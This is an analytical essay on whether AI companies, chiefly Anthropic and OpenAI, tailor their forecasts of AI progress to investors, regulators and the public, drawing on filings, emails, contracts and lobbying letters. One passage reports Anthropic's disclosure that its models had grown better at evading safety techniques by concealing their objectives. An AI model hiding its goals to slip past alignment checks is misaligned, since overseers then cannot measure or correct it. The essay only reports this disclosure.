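Anthropic's public statements from the same year make it less likely that the company invented the date in the deck. In March 2023, it wrote in its essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that AI might have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, perhaps starting within the coming decade. That August, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Counting from August 2023, that is roughly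 the same timeline he gave investors in the deck.

The public did not hear the commercial conclusion that the leading companies would become impossible to catch. Advertising it would have been awkward for Anthropic, because *Core Views* also said the company did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and an advantage that only the leaders can win gives every lab a reason to race. The two versions seem to reflect the same belief, with Anthropic choosing what to disclose to each audience.

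Anthropic raised $450 million in May 2023, and Amazon agreed that September to invest up to $4 billion. Nobody outside those negotiations knows whether the prediction about 2025 and 2026 persuaded anyone.

### OpenAI's early emails

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. OpenAI responded that March by publishing some of his emails with the other founders. More of the emails became public as court exhibits in November.

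The best-known email is from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director. In January 2016 he wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". The exchange is direct evidence that the need to recruit shaped OpenAI's public stance, and that its founders expected to change that stance later. But it concerns a policy, and someone who would time a policy to attract staff might still insist on giving an honest forecast.

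An email about OpenAI's funding bears more directly on exaggeration. In November 2015, as the founders prepared to announce OpenAI, Musk argued against saying that they had $100 million, because that would sound "hopeless" next to the spending of Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. OpenAI announced $1 billion. In 2024 it said that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from everyone else. The founders chose the figure for its effect on listeners, though Musk's offer meant it was not simply false at the time.

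In the same email, Musk suggested writing the launch announcement for the general public and linking to a longer, more technical version for recruits. Companies often do this, and it misleads nobody if the two versions agree.

The emails also contain a rare private forecast to compare with a public one. At the end of January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI development at Tesla, argued that OpenAI should attach itself to the carmaker for funding. He wrote that Tesla could sell a lot of vehicles with a working self-driving system in "~2-3 years". Musk forwarded the email to OpenAI's leaders on 1 February and called it "exactly right". On an investor call six days later, he said that in three months, or six at most, a Tesla could drive itself across the United States.

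The public date is much earlier, as one would expect from someone trying to impress investors. But the two dates are for different milestones, and a single demonstration on a planned route is far easier than a system that customers can rely on. Musk may also have been agreeing with Karpathy's argument about funding rather than his forecast. The private forecast was still several years too early. Musk and Karpathy had no investors to impress in that email, so sincere overconfidence must explain at least part of Tesla's record of missed dates.

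Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, in 2026. Documents unsealed beforehand included a diary in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked himself in 2017 what would take him to $1 billion. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary out of context. The entry shows that a founder thought about his own wealth while the company was deciding on its structure, but it has no bearing on any forecast. The case concerned promises to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, so the lawyers had little reason to look for private estimates of when AI would automate research.

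### The clause that put a price on AGI

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once gave OpenAI a direct motive to claim rapid progress. When Microsoft began investing in 2019, it received rights to OpenAI's technology only up to the point where OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and its nonprofit board would decide when the company had built one. By declaring AGI, the board could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable technology.

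The definition of AGI was vague and declaring it was valuable, so a dispute was likely. In 2023 the companies added a second test. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would pass it with systems capable of generating the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Wired reported in 2025 that Microsoft had to approve any claim to have passed this test, but that OpenAI's board could still declare AGI by itself under the original definition. The second test was based on what systems were capable of earning, so even this financial test would have required a forecast.

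| Terms from | Who decided that OpenAI had reached AGI | What Microsoft stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Rights to AGI and later technology |
| 2023 | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft's approval for the added profit test | Much the same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to checking by a panel of independent experts | Its share of OpenAI's revenue and some rights to research methods, but not its rights to models and products, which run to 2032 |
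| April 2026 | No longer matters for the revenue share | Nothing from the revenue share, which runs to 2030 whatever OpenAI's technical progress, up to a cap |

OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, and their leaders' public statements matched those interests. In December 2024 Sam Altman said that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and matter much less. That view suits someone who may want to declare AGI, because a less momentous AGI is easier to reach. Two months later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He said the real test was whether AI could lift economic growth to about 10%, a standard that would have delayed a declaration for years.

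Both men had other reasons to say these things and may well have believed them. Many economists would agree with Nadella that a technology's effect on growth matters more than its makers' opinion of it. The clause shows what each company wanted the public and the courts to accept as AGI, but not what either man privately expected.

The revenue-share clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft probably wasn't the main reason for OpenAI's dates. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft would have lost its share of OpenAI's revenue if a panel found that OpenAI had built AGI. Press reports put that share at 20%, or $20 billion of the $100 billion in revenue that OpenAI projected for 2028. OpenAI announced its March 2028 goal the same day as those terms. In April 2026 the companies removed the link between the revenue share and technical progress, so OpenAI no longer stood to save this money. It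 still kept the goal, and in September it announced that it had reached the earlier one, for a research intern. This is only modest evidence, because OpenAI would have looked foolish if it had dropped a public goal after six months.

### Liability for claims in a share offering

A company takes a bigger legal risk by making an untrue claim in an S-1 than by making the same claim on a podcast. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue if the final registration document misstated a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. They can also sue if the company left out a fact needed to avoid misleading them.

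The company cannot defend itself by showing that it made an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability if they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to question bold claims before publication. Buyers can recover at most the offering price of their shares. Anthropic's offering was 1,127 million shares at $83 each, so the theoretical limit is about $94 billion. If an untrue statement caused the share price to fall by a tenth, buyers could claim about $9 billion.

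| Where the claim appears | Must investors prove intent or recklessness? | Statutory protection for forecasts? |
|---|---|---|
| A private company's pitch deck | Yes, under the main federal fraud rule | No |
| A listed company's call with investors | Yes | Yes, if it gives proper warnings |
| An S-1 for a first sale of shares | Not to sue the company under Section 11 | No |

The protection in the last column is the safe harbour that Congress created in 1995 for forward-looking statements. A listed company is protected if it attaches meaningful warnings to a forecast, as Meta tried to do at the start of its investor call, or if the people suing cannot prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings. Investors have no record of how a newly listed company's past forecasts turned out, and its owners have an unusually strong reason to inflate expectations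 just before they sell.

Even without the safe harbour, a company is not liable merely because its forecast turned out wrong. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about a pharmacy company, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration document is not an untrue statement of fact just because events disprove it. The company can be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if leaving out facts about the basis for the opinion made it misleading. Courts also consider specific warnings printed alongside a forecast.

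Suppose Anthropic had written in its S-1 that it expected AI to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Missing the date would probably not make the company liable if its researchers really expected this, but it would be in serious trouble if it had forecast 2032 internally. The law therefore penalises a gap between public and private forecasts, which is what outsiders would like to detect, and does much less to correct sincere optimism. Even a failed lawsuit costs money, so lawyers have good reason to advise leaving the date out.

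Such advice can matter a great deal, as shown by companies that go public by merging with a listed shell called a special-purpose acquisition company (SPAC). For years, many lawyers thought the safe harbour covered these mergers. Companies that merged with SPACs commonly published revenue forecasts for several years ahead, while companies in ordinary offerings almost never did. Some of the difference may have come from the companies themselves, since those with little revenue had the most need to talk about the future. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) closed off the safe harbour for SPACs in 2024.

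### Limits on publicity before a sale

US law also restricts what a company may say outside its S-1. Before it files publicly, it may not offer its shares to the general public, and the SEC may treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. Rule 135 allows a short notice with basic facts about the sale. Anthropic cited this rule when it announced its confidential filing in June, and left out the price and the number of shares. Anthropic (2026) announced the public filing in October with almost as little detail. The notice gave the stock exchange, the trading symbol and two banks' addresses, but did not mention what AI might soon do.

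A company preparing a share offering can keep releasing the kind of factual information it normally gives customers, but if it is not yet listed, this exception does not cover forecasts. Anthropic would therefore take less legal risk by launching a model during the process than by predicting what the next one would do. Google ran into the risk of publicity in 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with its founders shortly before its share offering. Google added the whole interview to its registration document, where investors could sue over any errors in it.

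These rules explain less of Anthropic's caution than they seem to. Another exception protects many statements made more than 30 days before the public filing, provided they do not mention the offering. Anthropic published its June essay on recursive self-improvement 144 days before it filed publicly, so it might well have been free to include Jack Clark's 60% estimate, though careful lawyers would have preferred not to take the risk.

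The rules also let companies meet privately with large investors before and after the public filing, which is known as testing the waters. Investors could sue over false statements made in these meetings too. Farrell and Gibbons's model gives reason to expect the boldest claims there, where regulators and the public are not listening. What Anthropic told large investors in these meetings has not become public, though it would reveal more than anything in the S-1.

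### What Anthropic told buyers of its shares

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic repeated its main claim about how far it had automated its own work. It wrote that its models produce "a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research" (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company, its directors and its banks are responsible for the filing's accuracy, and the cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has not ruled on it.

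LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article in the French technology press, reports that Anthropic also said Claude now writes 90% of its own code. In June Anthropic had said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging. The two figures may not cover exactly the same code, but Anthropic did not retreat from its earlier claim when it became liable for mistakes, which makes it less likely that the June figure was hype.

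Anthropic's business plan also seems to depend on automating research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the company's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic made a similar argument in its 2023 pitch deck, though it presented a lead in AI as an opportunity for investors then and presents falling behind as a risk to them now. Its leaders have made this argument to two sets of investors under very different legal rules, which suggests that they believe it.

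*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, spread over roughly two decades. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion. At that rate, covering these commitments would take all of its revenue for just over 13 years, leaving nothing to pay staff. Anthropic therefore needs much higher revenue, and AI that speeds up its research is one way to get it.

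Anthropic's founders acknowledged the conflict of interest in a letter to investors, which Turner (2026) quotes in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*. They wrote that encouraging AI's benefits and guarding against its harms is partly "in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit company". The letter also includes their belief that AI could cure diseases including cancer and Alzheimer's, the kind of large, undated promise that carries little legal risk.

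### How one warning changed in fifteen days

The most important claim in Anthropic's filing concerns a safety-policy threshold, a capability level at which a lab's own published policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets one for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains two ways a company following this policy can reach the threshold.

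- **Replacing staff:** a model could stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- **Doubling the pace:** Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, as opposed to extra staff or chips, and the trend must seem likely to speed progress up further.

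Doubling researchers' productivity may not double the pace of progress, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish. If Anthropic's pace did double, improvements that would have taken until November 2028 would arrive by November 2027. The pace could double well before AI can replace the researchers.

In the original S-1 of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened. In its first amendment, on 2 November, it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration in time and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for a doubled pace. In the second amendment, on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

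Zinner compared the three texts and quoted the changes. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news article, translated much of the 2 November paragraph, including the admission about the past.

A suspicious reader could see this as a sales campaign. Anthropic went from a general warning to an announcement of success eight days before it priced its shares. As 凤凰网 notes, sceptics can point out that a share-offering document serves both to disclose and to promote, and investors may well pay more for a company whose AI is about to accelerate its own development.

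The law better explains the admission about the past. US courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California allowed part of a suit against Facebook to proceed on this ground. Facebook had warned that someone might misuse its users' data, but shareholders alleged it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Once Anthropic realised it had failed to spot an acceleration, its lawyers had good reason to change "may" to "have". The admission is also unflattering because it implies the company cannot always tell how fast its own technology is improving.

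The reason for the new wording about the threshold is harder to establish. According to Rijo, a first amendment usually either answers comments from the SEC's staff or updates the accounts, and this one updated the accounts to include the third quarter. But the staff could also have asked for other changes. The SEC normally waits at least 20 working days after a registration document takes effect before publishing its letters to the company, so any letters could appear from mid-December.

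Outside evidence suggests that the threshold was close. In an August risk report, Anthropic said leading indicators pointed to a less than twofold acceleration. It was fairly confident that its speedup in 2025 had come from causes other than AI, but believed its models had been key to sustaining the faster pace. METR, which reviewed an unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR published its review on 5 November, five days before the second amendment. Once the review was public, Anthropic may have found it riskier to tell investors only that it might meet the threshold soon.

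Earlier in the year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had raised a similar problem, criticising Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's later emphasis on acceleration therefore followed criticism from independent experts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company invented the subject for its share sale.

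Anthropic also did little to publicise the new claim. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. On 9 November, the day before the second amendment, Anthropic published a technical report in which it said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. In the filing, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. But someone who read only the filing could easily get a more dramatic impression.

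Anthropic based its decision partly on expectations, which are difficult for outsiders to assess. It had a sound reason to do so, because the work that produced a model is over by the time anyone can test it for evidence about research speed, and a company whose safety policy required proof would act too slowly. However, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR reported that it could not share Anthropic's forecasts for future models because of the company's redactions, which Anthropic said were meant to avoid helping other developers. Investors could sue if the stated expectation turned out to be insincere, but they cannot yet check whether it was reasonable.

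If Anthropic declares the threshold met, its policy calls for it to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for threats from both staff and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. The policy also sets out more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says Anthropic cannot commit to following these alone. A company that wanted only to look impressive might still accept the first set of measures, since they fall well short of halting development.

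### Why companies warn too much

In the S-1, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning may simply be legal protection. Lawyers add warnings freely because a company can lose a lawsuit over a danger it failed to mention, while nobody sues over a disclosed danger that never arrived. But executives don't usually give buyers of their shares a warning like this one, so it might also show unusual candour, or be the kind of advertisement that Serazio described.

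Anthropic's risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's and 50,400 for that of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Quantinuum does not claim that its technology might wipe out humanity, so much of the length of Anthropic's section must come from something other than warnings about extinction.

The wording of a risk warning matters more than its length. Nolan reports that Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A warning that AI "could pose" such a risk is compatible with any probability in that range, or a much smaller one. A warning is more informative when a lawyer could not have copied it from another company's filing. Anthropic wrote, for instance, that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques by concealing their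 objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. It is hard to see how this admission about its own product would help sell shares.

Mowshowitz even thinks Anthropic played the danger *down* in its filing. In his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment largely as an ordinary engineering problem and makes itself sound as normal as it can while still claiming a grand mission. Nolan calls the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to go public. He is comparing the filing with those of other companies, and by that standard it is extraordinary, while Mowshowitz is comparing it with what Anthropic's own leaders say in public, which makes it look fairly mild.

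### SpaceX and xAI

Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took over xAI in February 2026 and later published a prospectus, which can be compared with his public claims in a similar way. The clearest example concerns data centres rather than automated research. At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two years, or three at the latest. Reuters reported in April that SpaceX had warned prospective investors that its plans for computing in orbit were at an early stage, relied on unproven technology and might never be commercially viable. Someone who had read only the filing would have no reason to expect success by 2029, although the warning does not contradict Musk, because an unproven plan can still be likely to succeed.

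A contract in SpaceX's prospectus bears more directly on what the company expects from its own AI. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, SpaceX rents computing capacity in two data-centre clusters to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, under a contract that runs until May 2029. Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2027 at the latest. If SpaceX were confident that xAI could build such a system first, we might expect it to keep that capacity for xAI instead of renting it to a rival.

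There are innocent explanations for renting the computers to Anthropic. xAI may have had more chips than it could use, and $15 billion a year is a lot of money. SpaceX can also take the computers back, because either side may cancel on 90 days' notice. The same clause makes the contract weaker evidence of what Anthropic believes about the next three years, since the deal runs to 2029 but Anthropic could leave after paying about $3.75 billion.

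Public announcements and formal filings can also differ in which deals they include. capefearadvisors found that CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, had announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but had not mentioned it in any of its SEC filings. A company might omit a contract because it is too small to matter to investors, so the omission is not a sign of deceit. But a reader who adds up figures from press releases may be counting money that the companies have not described in a document they could be sued over.

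### How much difference liability made

Legal liability does not seem to have weakened Anthropic's claims about its present work. The share of code reported in the S-1 is higher than in the June essay, and the statements about research speed grew stronger with each amendment. But the company's claims about the future are vaguer than those of its co-founder Clark, who gave a probability and a year. Its statement about meeting its threshold includes neither.

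The law doesn't explain all of this vagueness. In May 2026, before Anthropic had submitted a draft S-1, the company published a research agenda that touched on the same subject. Axios's account of the agenda attributed the 2028 date to Clark. The June essay had no date either. Clark can publish a personal estimate in his own newsletter, but a statement from the whole company has to satisfy colleagues who disagree with him, and the easiest way to do that is to leave out the number. The company's lawyers were presumably reading everything by June, so only the May agenda helps much to separate internal disagreement from legal caution.

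Anthropic's stock market listing will help to show why it has been vague about when research will be automated. As a listed company, it can use the safe harbour for forecasts made outside its initial offering. If it now starts to publish dates, fear of liability was probably holding it back; if it stays vague, disagreement inside the company becomes the more likely reason. OpenAI, by contrast, has already named March 2028 in public and has filed confidentially to sell shares, so its lawyers will have to decide whether to repeat that date in its S-1.

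## Claims made to governments about national security and regulation

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027 (Anthropic, 2025). It was responding to a request for ideas for a national AI plan from the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. Anthropic used the term for a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works by itself on a computer for days or weeks, and can control laboratory equipment. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical analysis, took this to include automating AI research fully or almost fully. Anthropic's S-1, almost twenty months later, gave no date for automated research, a less ambitious milestone than powerful AI.

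If Anthropic adjusted its dates to its audience, we would expect it to give officials an earlier or firmer date than everyone else. The company and its chief executive described much the same milestone four times in early 2025, once in an essay about the Chinese lab DeepSeek (Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*).

| When | Audience | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| January | Readers of Amodei's essay | "Most likely" in 2026–2027 |
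| 6 March | White House officials | "Could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027"; "will be built during this Administration" |
| March | Readers of Anthropic's website | "We expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| March | Foreign-policy specialists | Within two to four years, with 70–80% confidence |

Anthropic worded its early 2027 date most tentatively when addressing officials, but promised them without qualification that powerful AI would arrive under Donald Trump, whose term ends in January 2029. Anthropic had reason to be surer of this deadline because it is almost two years later, but the company was also telling a president that the outcome would be his responsibility.

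All four statements could be true, since someone might think there is a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027 and a 75% chance by 2029. But Redwood Research noted that some of Anthropic's phrases implied a probability above 50% and others perhaps only above 25%. It assumed the company meant about 50%. Its own estimate was 6%.

Anthropic presented the boldest version of the claim to the general public, on its website. It credited the claim to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay in which Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but left out his caveat that it might take much longer.

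### What Anthropic asked for

A near date strengthened the case for most of Anthropic's requests.

| Request | How a near date helps | Who would gain and who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, and tighten other chip exports | China would have little time to develop good chips of its own | US labs would face weaker competition; Nvidia would lose sales |
| Add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 | Power lines and plants take years to approve and build | US labs would gain; the public might bear some of the cost |
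| Use AI wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video | Agencies that waited would soon fall far behind | AI companies would gain a huge customer; taxpayers would pay |
| Build up federal testing of AI for security risks | Officials would need the tests before the dangerous models existed | The government would learn more; labs would bear costs if testing became compulsory |

Anthropic wanted about as much new power capacity for AI alone as the whole United States added in 2024, which OpenAI put at 51 gigawatts in a later letter to the same office. Anthropic projected that training a single leading model would take five gigawatts by 2027.

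Anthropic's request for testing requirements fits a purely commercial motive less well. The company wrote that developers like itself should have to test their systems if evidence showed critical national security risks. It also volunteered that its newest model had made "concerning improvements" in helping with aspects of biological weapons development.

When the White House published its AI plan in July 2025, Anthropic said many of the recommendations reflected its submission, but called strict export controls a crucial next step. The administration had restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China that April but agreed in July to allow them again, so Anthropic did not get the policy that depended most on its forecast of when powerful AI would arrive.

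### Why export controls need a near date

Amodei published his essay on DeepSeek after the company's cheap new model set off a 17% fall in Nvidia's share price. In it, he disagreed with people who took DeepSeek's success as proof that export controls had failed.

1. AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.
2. It will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek doesn't change this, because its low costs fit a trend in which the price of a given ability falls about fourfold each year.
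3. Several US companies will have enough chips by then. China's own chips won't be competitive any time soon, and smugglers can hide $1 billion of chips much more easily than $100 billion.
4. Well-enforced export controls will therefore decide whether China has such AI too.
5. If only the United States and its allies have it, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help to build smarter AI.

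The argument depends on the date in its second step. If powerful AI arrived in 2040, China might have built a strong chip industry by then, partly in response to the controls. In that case, the United States would have given up years of chip sales for very little benefit.

Amodei made the same case a year later in *The Adolescence of Technology*, with a less specific date. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as writing that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips, and that the "critical period" very likely falls within those years. The new wording still supports the policy but is much harder to prove wrong than "2026–2027".

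Anthropic had an obvious interest in keeping chips from a competitor. Amodei also had to satisfy investors, who wanted to hear that DeepSeek had not caught up, and officials, who had to believe that China was a serious threat. He told both that DeepSeek had roughly matched US models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost, though not nearly as low as people had suggested. This fits either message. And he had called for stronger export controls weeks earlier, before DeepSeek's success gave him a new commercial reason to do so.

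### OpenAI's deadline came from China

OpenAI answered the same White House request a week after Anthropic. In the covering letter, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the American industry "approaches" AGI but did not say when it would get there. The only deadline in the letter is 2030, the year by which China's leaders want to lead the world in AI. This deadline is useful for lobbying because OpenAI is not the one that has to meet it, and the case for urgency does not depend on when AGI arrives.

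Lehane tied OpenAI's legal problems to competition with China. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and he argued that any resulting laws would be easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He also argued that Chinese labs would train on copyrighted material whatever American courts decided. OpenAI therefore wanted protection from state rules on the most advanced models and the freedom to train on copyrighted work. Both would have saved it money even without Chinese competition.

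In *OpenAI #11*, Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of "full jingoism" from the first paragraph. He had also criticised Anthropic for pushing existential risk aside. Anthropic's submission discusses biological weapons, cyberattacks and theft at length, but mentions the danger of losing control of AI mainly in a proposed study of security for "highly agentic" models.

Fifteen months later, Anthropic's public essay on recursive self-improvement had almost the reverse emphasis. Loss of control was one of its main concerns, and Goldstein (2026) points out in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the word "China" never appears. Anthropic seems to have tailored its reasons to its readers much more than it tailored its dates. Goldstein also told his foreign-policy readers that Anthropic was warning of a breakthrough "perhaps two years away", but the essay gives no date,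 so policymakers who relied on his article would have come away with a timeline that the company had not published.

On 27 October 2025, the day before Altman and Pachocki announced March 2028 as their goal for an automated AI researcher, Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House on OpenAI's behalf. He asked for 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year, about twice what the US had added in 2024. He again cited China's 2030 goal, and noted that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024. OpenAI could have used its March 2028 goal to support the request, but the eleven-page letter doesn't mention an automated researcher or any date for one.

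Lehane's letter counts against the idea that labs always give governments an early automation date when they want something. He probably had better arguments. He promised work for electricians and mechanics, and cited an internal estimate that the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to economic output over three years. Mentioning a machine that replaces researchers would have been awkward in a letter about creating jobs, and it might have prompted officials to ask about safeguards.

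### What Altman told officials in private

Both of Lehane's letters were public documents. Two private conversations give a better idea of what officials hear when nobody else is listening.

In January 2025, shortly before the inauguration, Altman spoke to Trump by phone for 25 minutes. He said the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's administration, according to three people familiar with the call (The Japan Times (2025)). He presented a $100 billion data-centre deal with Oracle and SoftBank as the way to achieve it before China. Altman used a timeline to promote a project to the president-elect, much as Anthropic had used one to promote its 2023 funding round.

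But Altman had already said almost the same thing in public. In an interview that Bloomberg Businessweek published on 5 January, he said AGI would "probably" arrive during this president's term. He gave the same timeframe on the call but, if the sources reported the call accurately, left out "probably", though people summarising a phone call from memory often omit such words.

In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that, starting in 2017, Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, he replied "I've heard things" when officials asked for his source. Kanchwala's *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026) adds that he promised evidence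 and never supplied it. An official who looked into the claim found nothing to support it and concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Neither article includes a response from Altman to this accusation. OpenAI did respond to a related claim that its leaders had considered making countries such as China and Russia bid against each other for its technology. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* quotes the company as saying it was exploring ways to encourage cooperation between nations. The New Yorker, which said it had seen documents from the time, reported that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees talked of resigning.

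Altman might have been repeating a rumour he believed. In July 2017 China did publish a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, although that is very different from a secret AGI project. Even if he did believe the rumour, he asked for billions on the basis of a claim he could not support. Kanchwala also reports that Altman stressed national competition to officials, and danger and international coordination to people worried about safety. This is the clearest reported case of an AI executive changing the argument depending on the audience. However, intelligence agencies had some means of checking his claim about a rival's activities, whereas they have much less chance of checking a forecast about OpenAI's own research.

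### How regulation could protect the companies that ask for it

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark, who then called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, The Decoder reported. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic. Amodei rejected the charge and stressed how much he agreed with Vice President JD Vance (Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

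Rules can help a large company in several ways even when they cost it money.

- **Fixed costs:** suppose every lab has to spend $20 million a year on tests and reports. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its income on this. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%.
- **Familiar requirements:** a law based on one lab's existing safety policy costs that lab little and forces its rivals to change.
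- **Limits on open models:** a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so strict rules on withdrawing dangerous models would fall hardest on companies that give theirs away.
- **A slower race:** if everybody has to slow down equally, the company in front stays in front.

Predicting a near date for automation makes it easier for AI companies to get the policies they want. Legislators who think they have two years to act will spend less time consulting small companies and are more likely to start from a draft that a large lab has already written.

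Exemptions can remove much of the burden on start-ups. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for lighter treatment of smaller companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 safety law that Anthropic supported, applies its heaviest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that line, the hypothetical $20 million would be 4% of revenue. The law therefore doesn't fit Sacks's claim about start-ups well, but it could still give a large lab an advantage over medium-sized ones.

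### Three proposals from autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei said that labs had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. One of his two reasons was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. METR's October assessment supported that claim, which is consistent with a sincere change of mind. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objected that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and boasting of a $30 trillion market. This objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because it concerns who should have the power to set the pace.

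Three more detailed proposals followed.

| Proposal | Likely to gain | Likely to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October | Large labs, which would face fairly light federal rules and fewer state ones | States, and anyone harmed by a model that officials could not block in time |
| Amodei's plan, November | The leading labs, if all their rivals have to wait too; outside evaluators | Chipmakers, customers, and smaller labs covered by the rules |
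| OpenAI's capability limits, November | Labs behind the leader, and labs whose progress the chosen measure misses | Whichever lab reaches a limit first |

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

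Sacks's theory predicts that Anthropic would privately push for heavy rules that only a rich company could afford, but its private draft was lighter than its critics wanted. That weakens the theory. Anthropic may still have been seeking an advantage, because a company can also benefit from keeping rules weak.

Amodei had publicly called for a slowdown the month before, but the leaked draft bill that legislators saw would have given the government little power to impose one. Anthropic may have written the bill before his call, or included only what it thought Congress would pass. A critic could reasonably reply that a company that believes the danger is close should at least ask for more.

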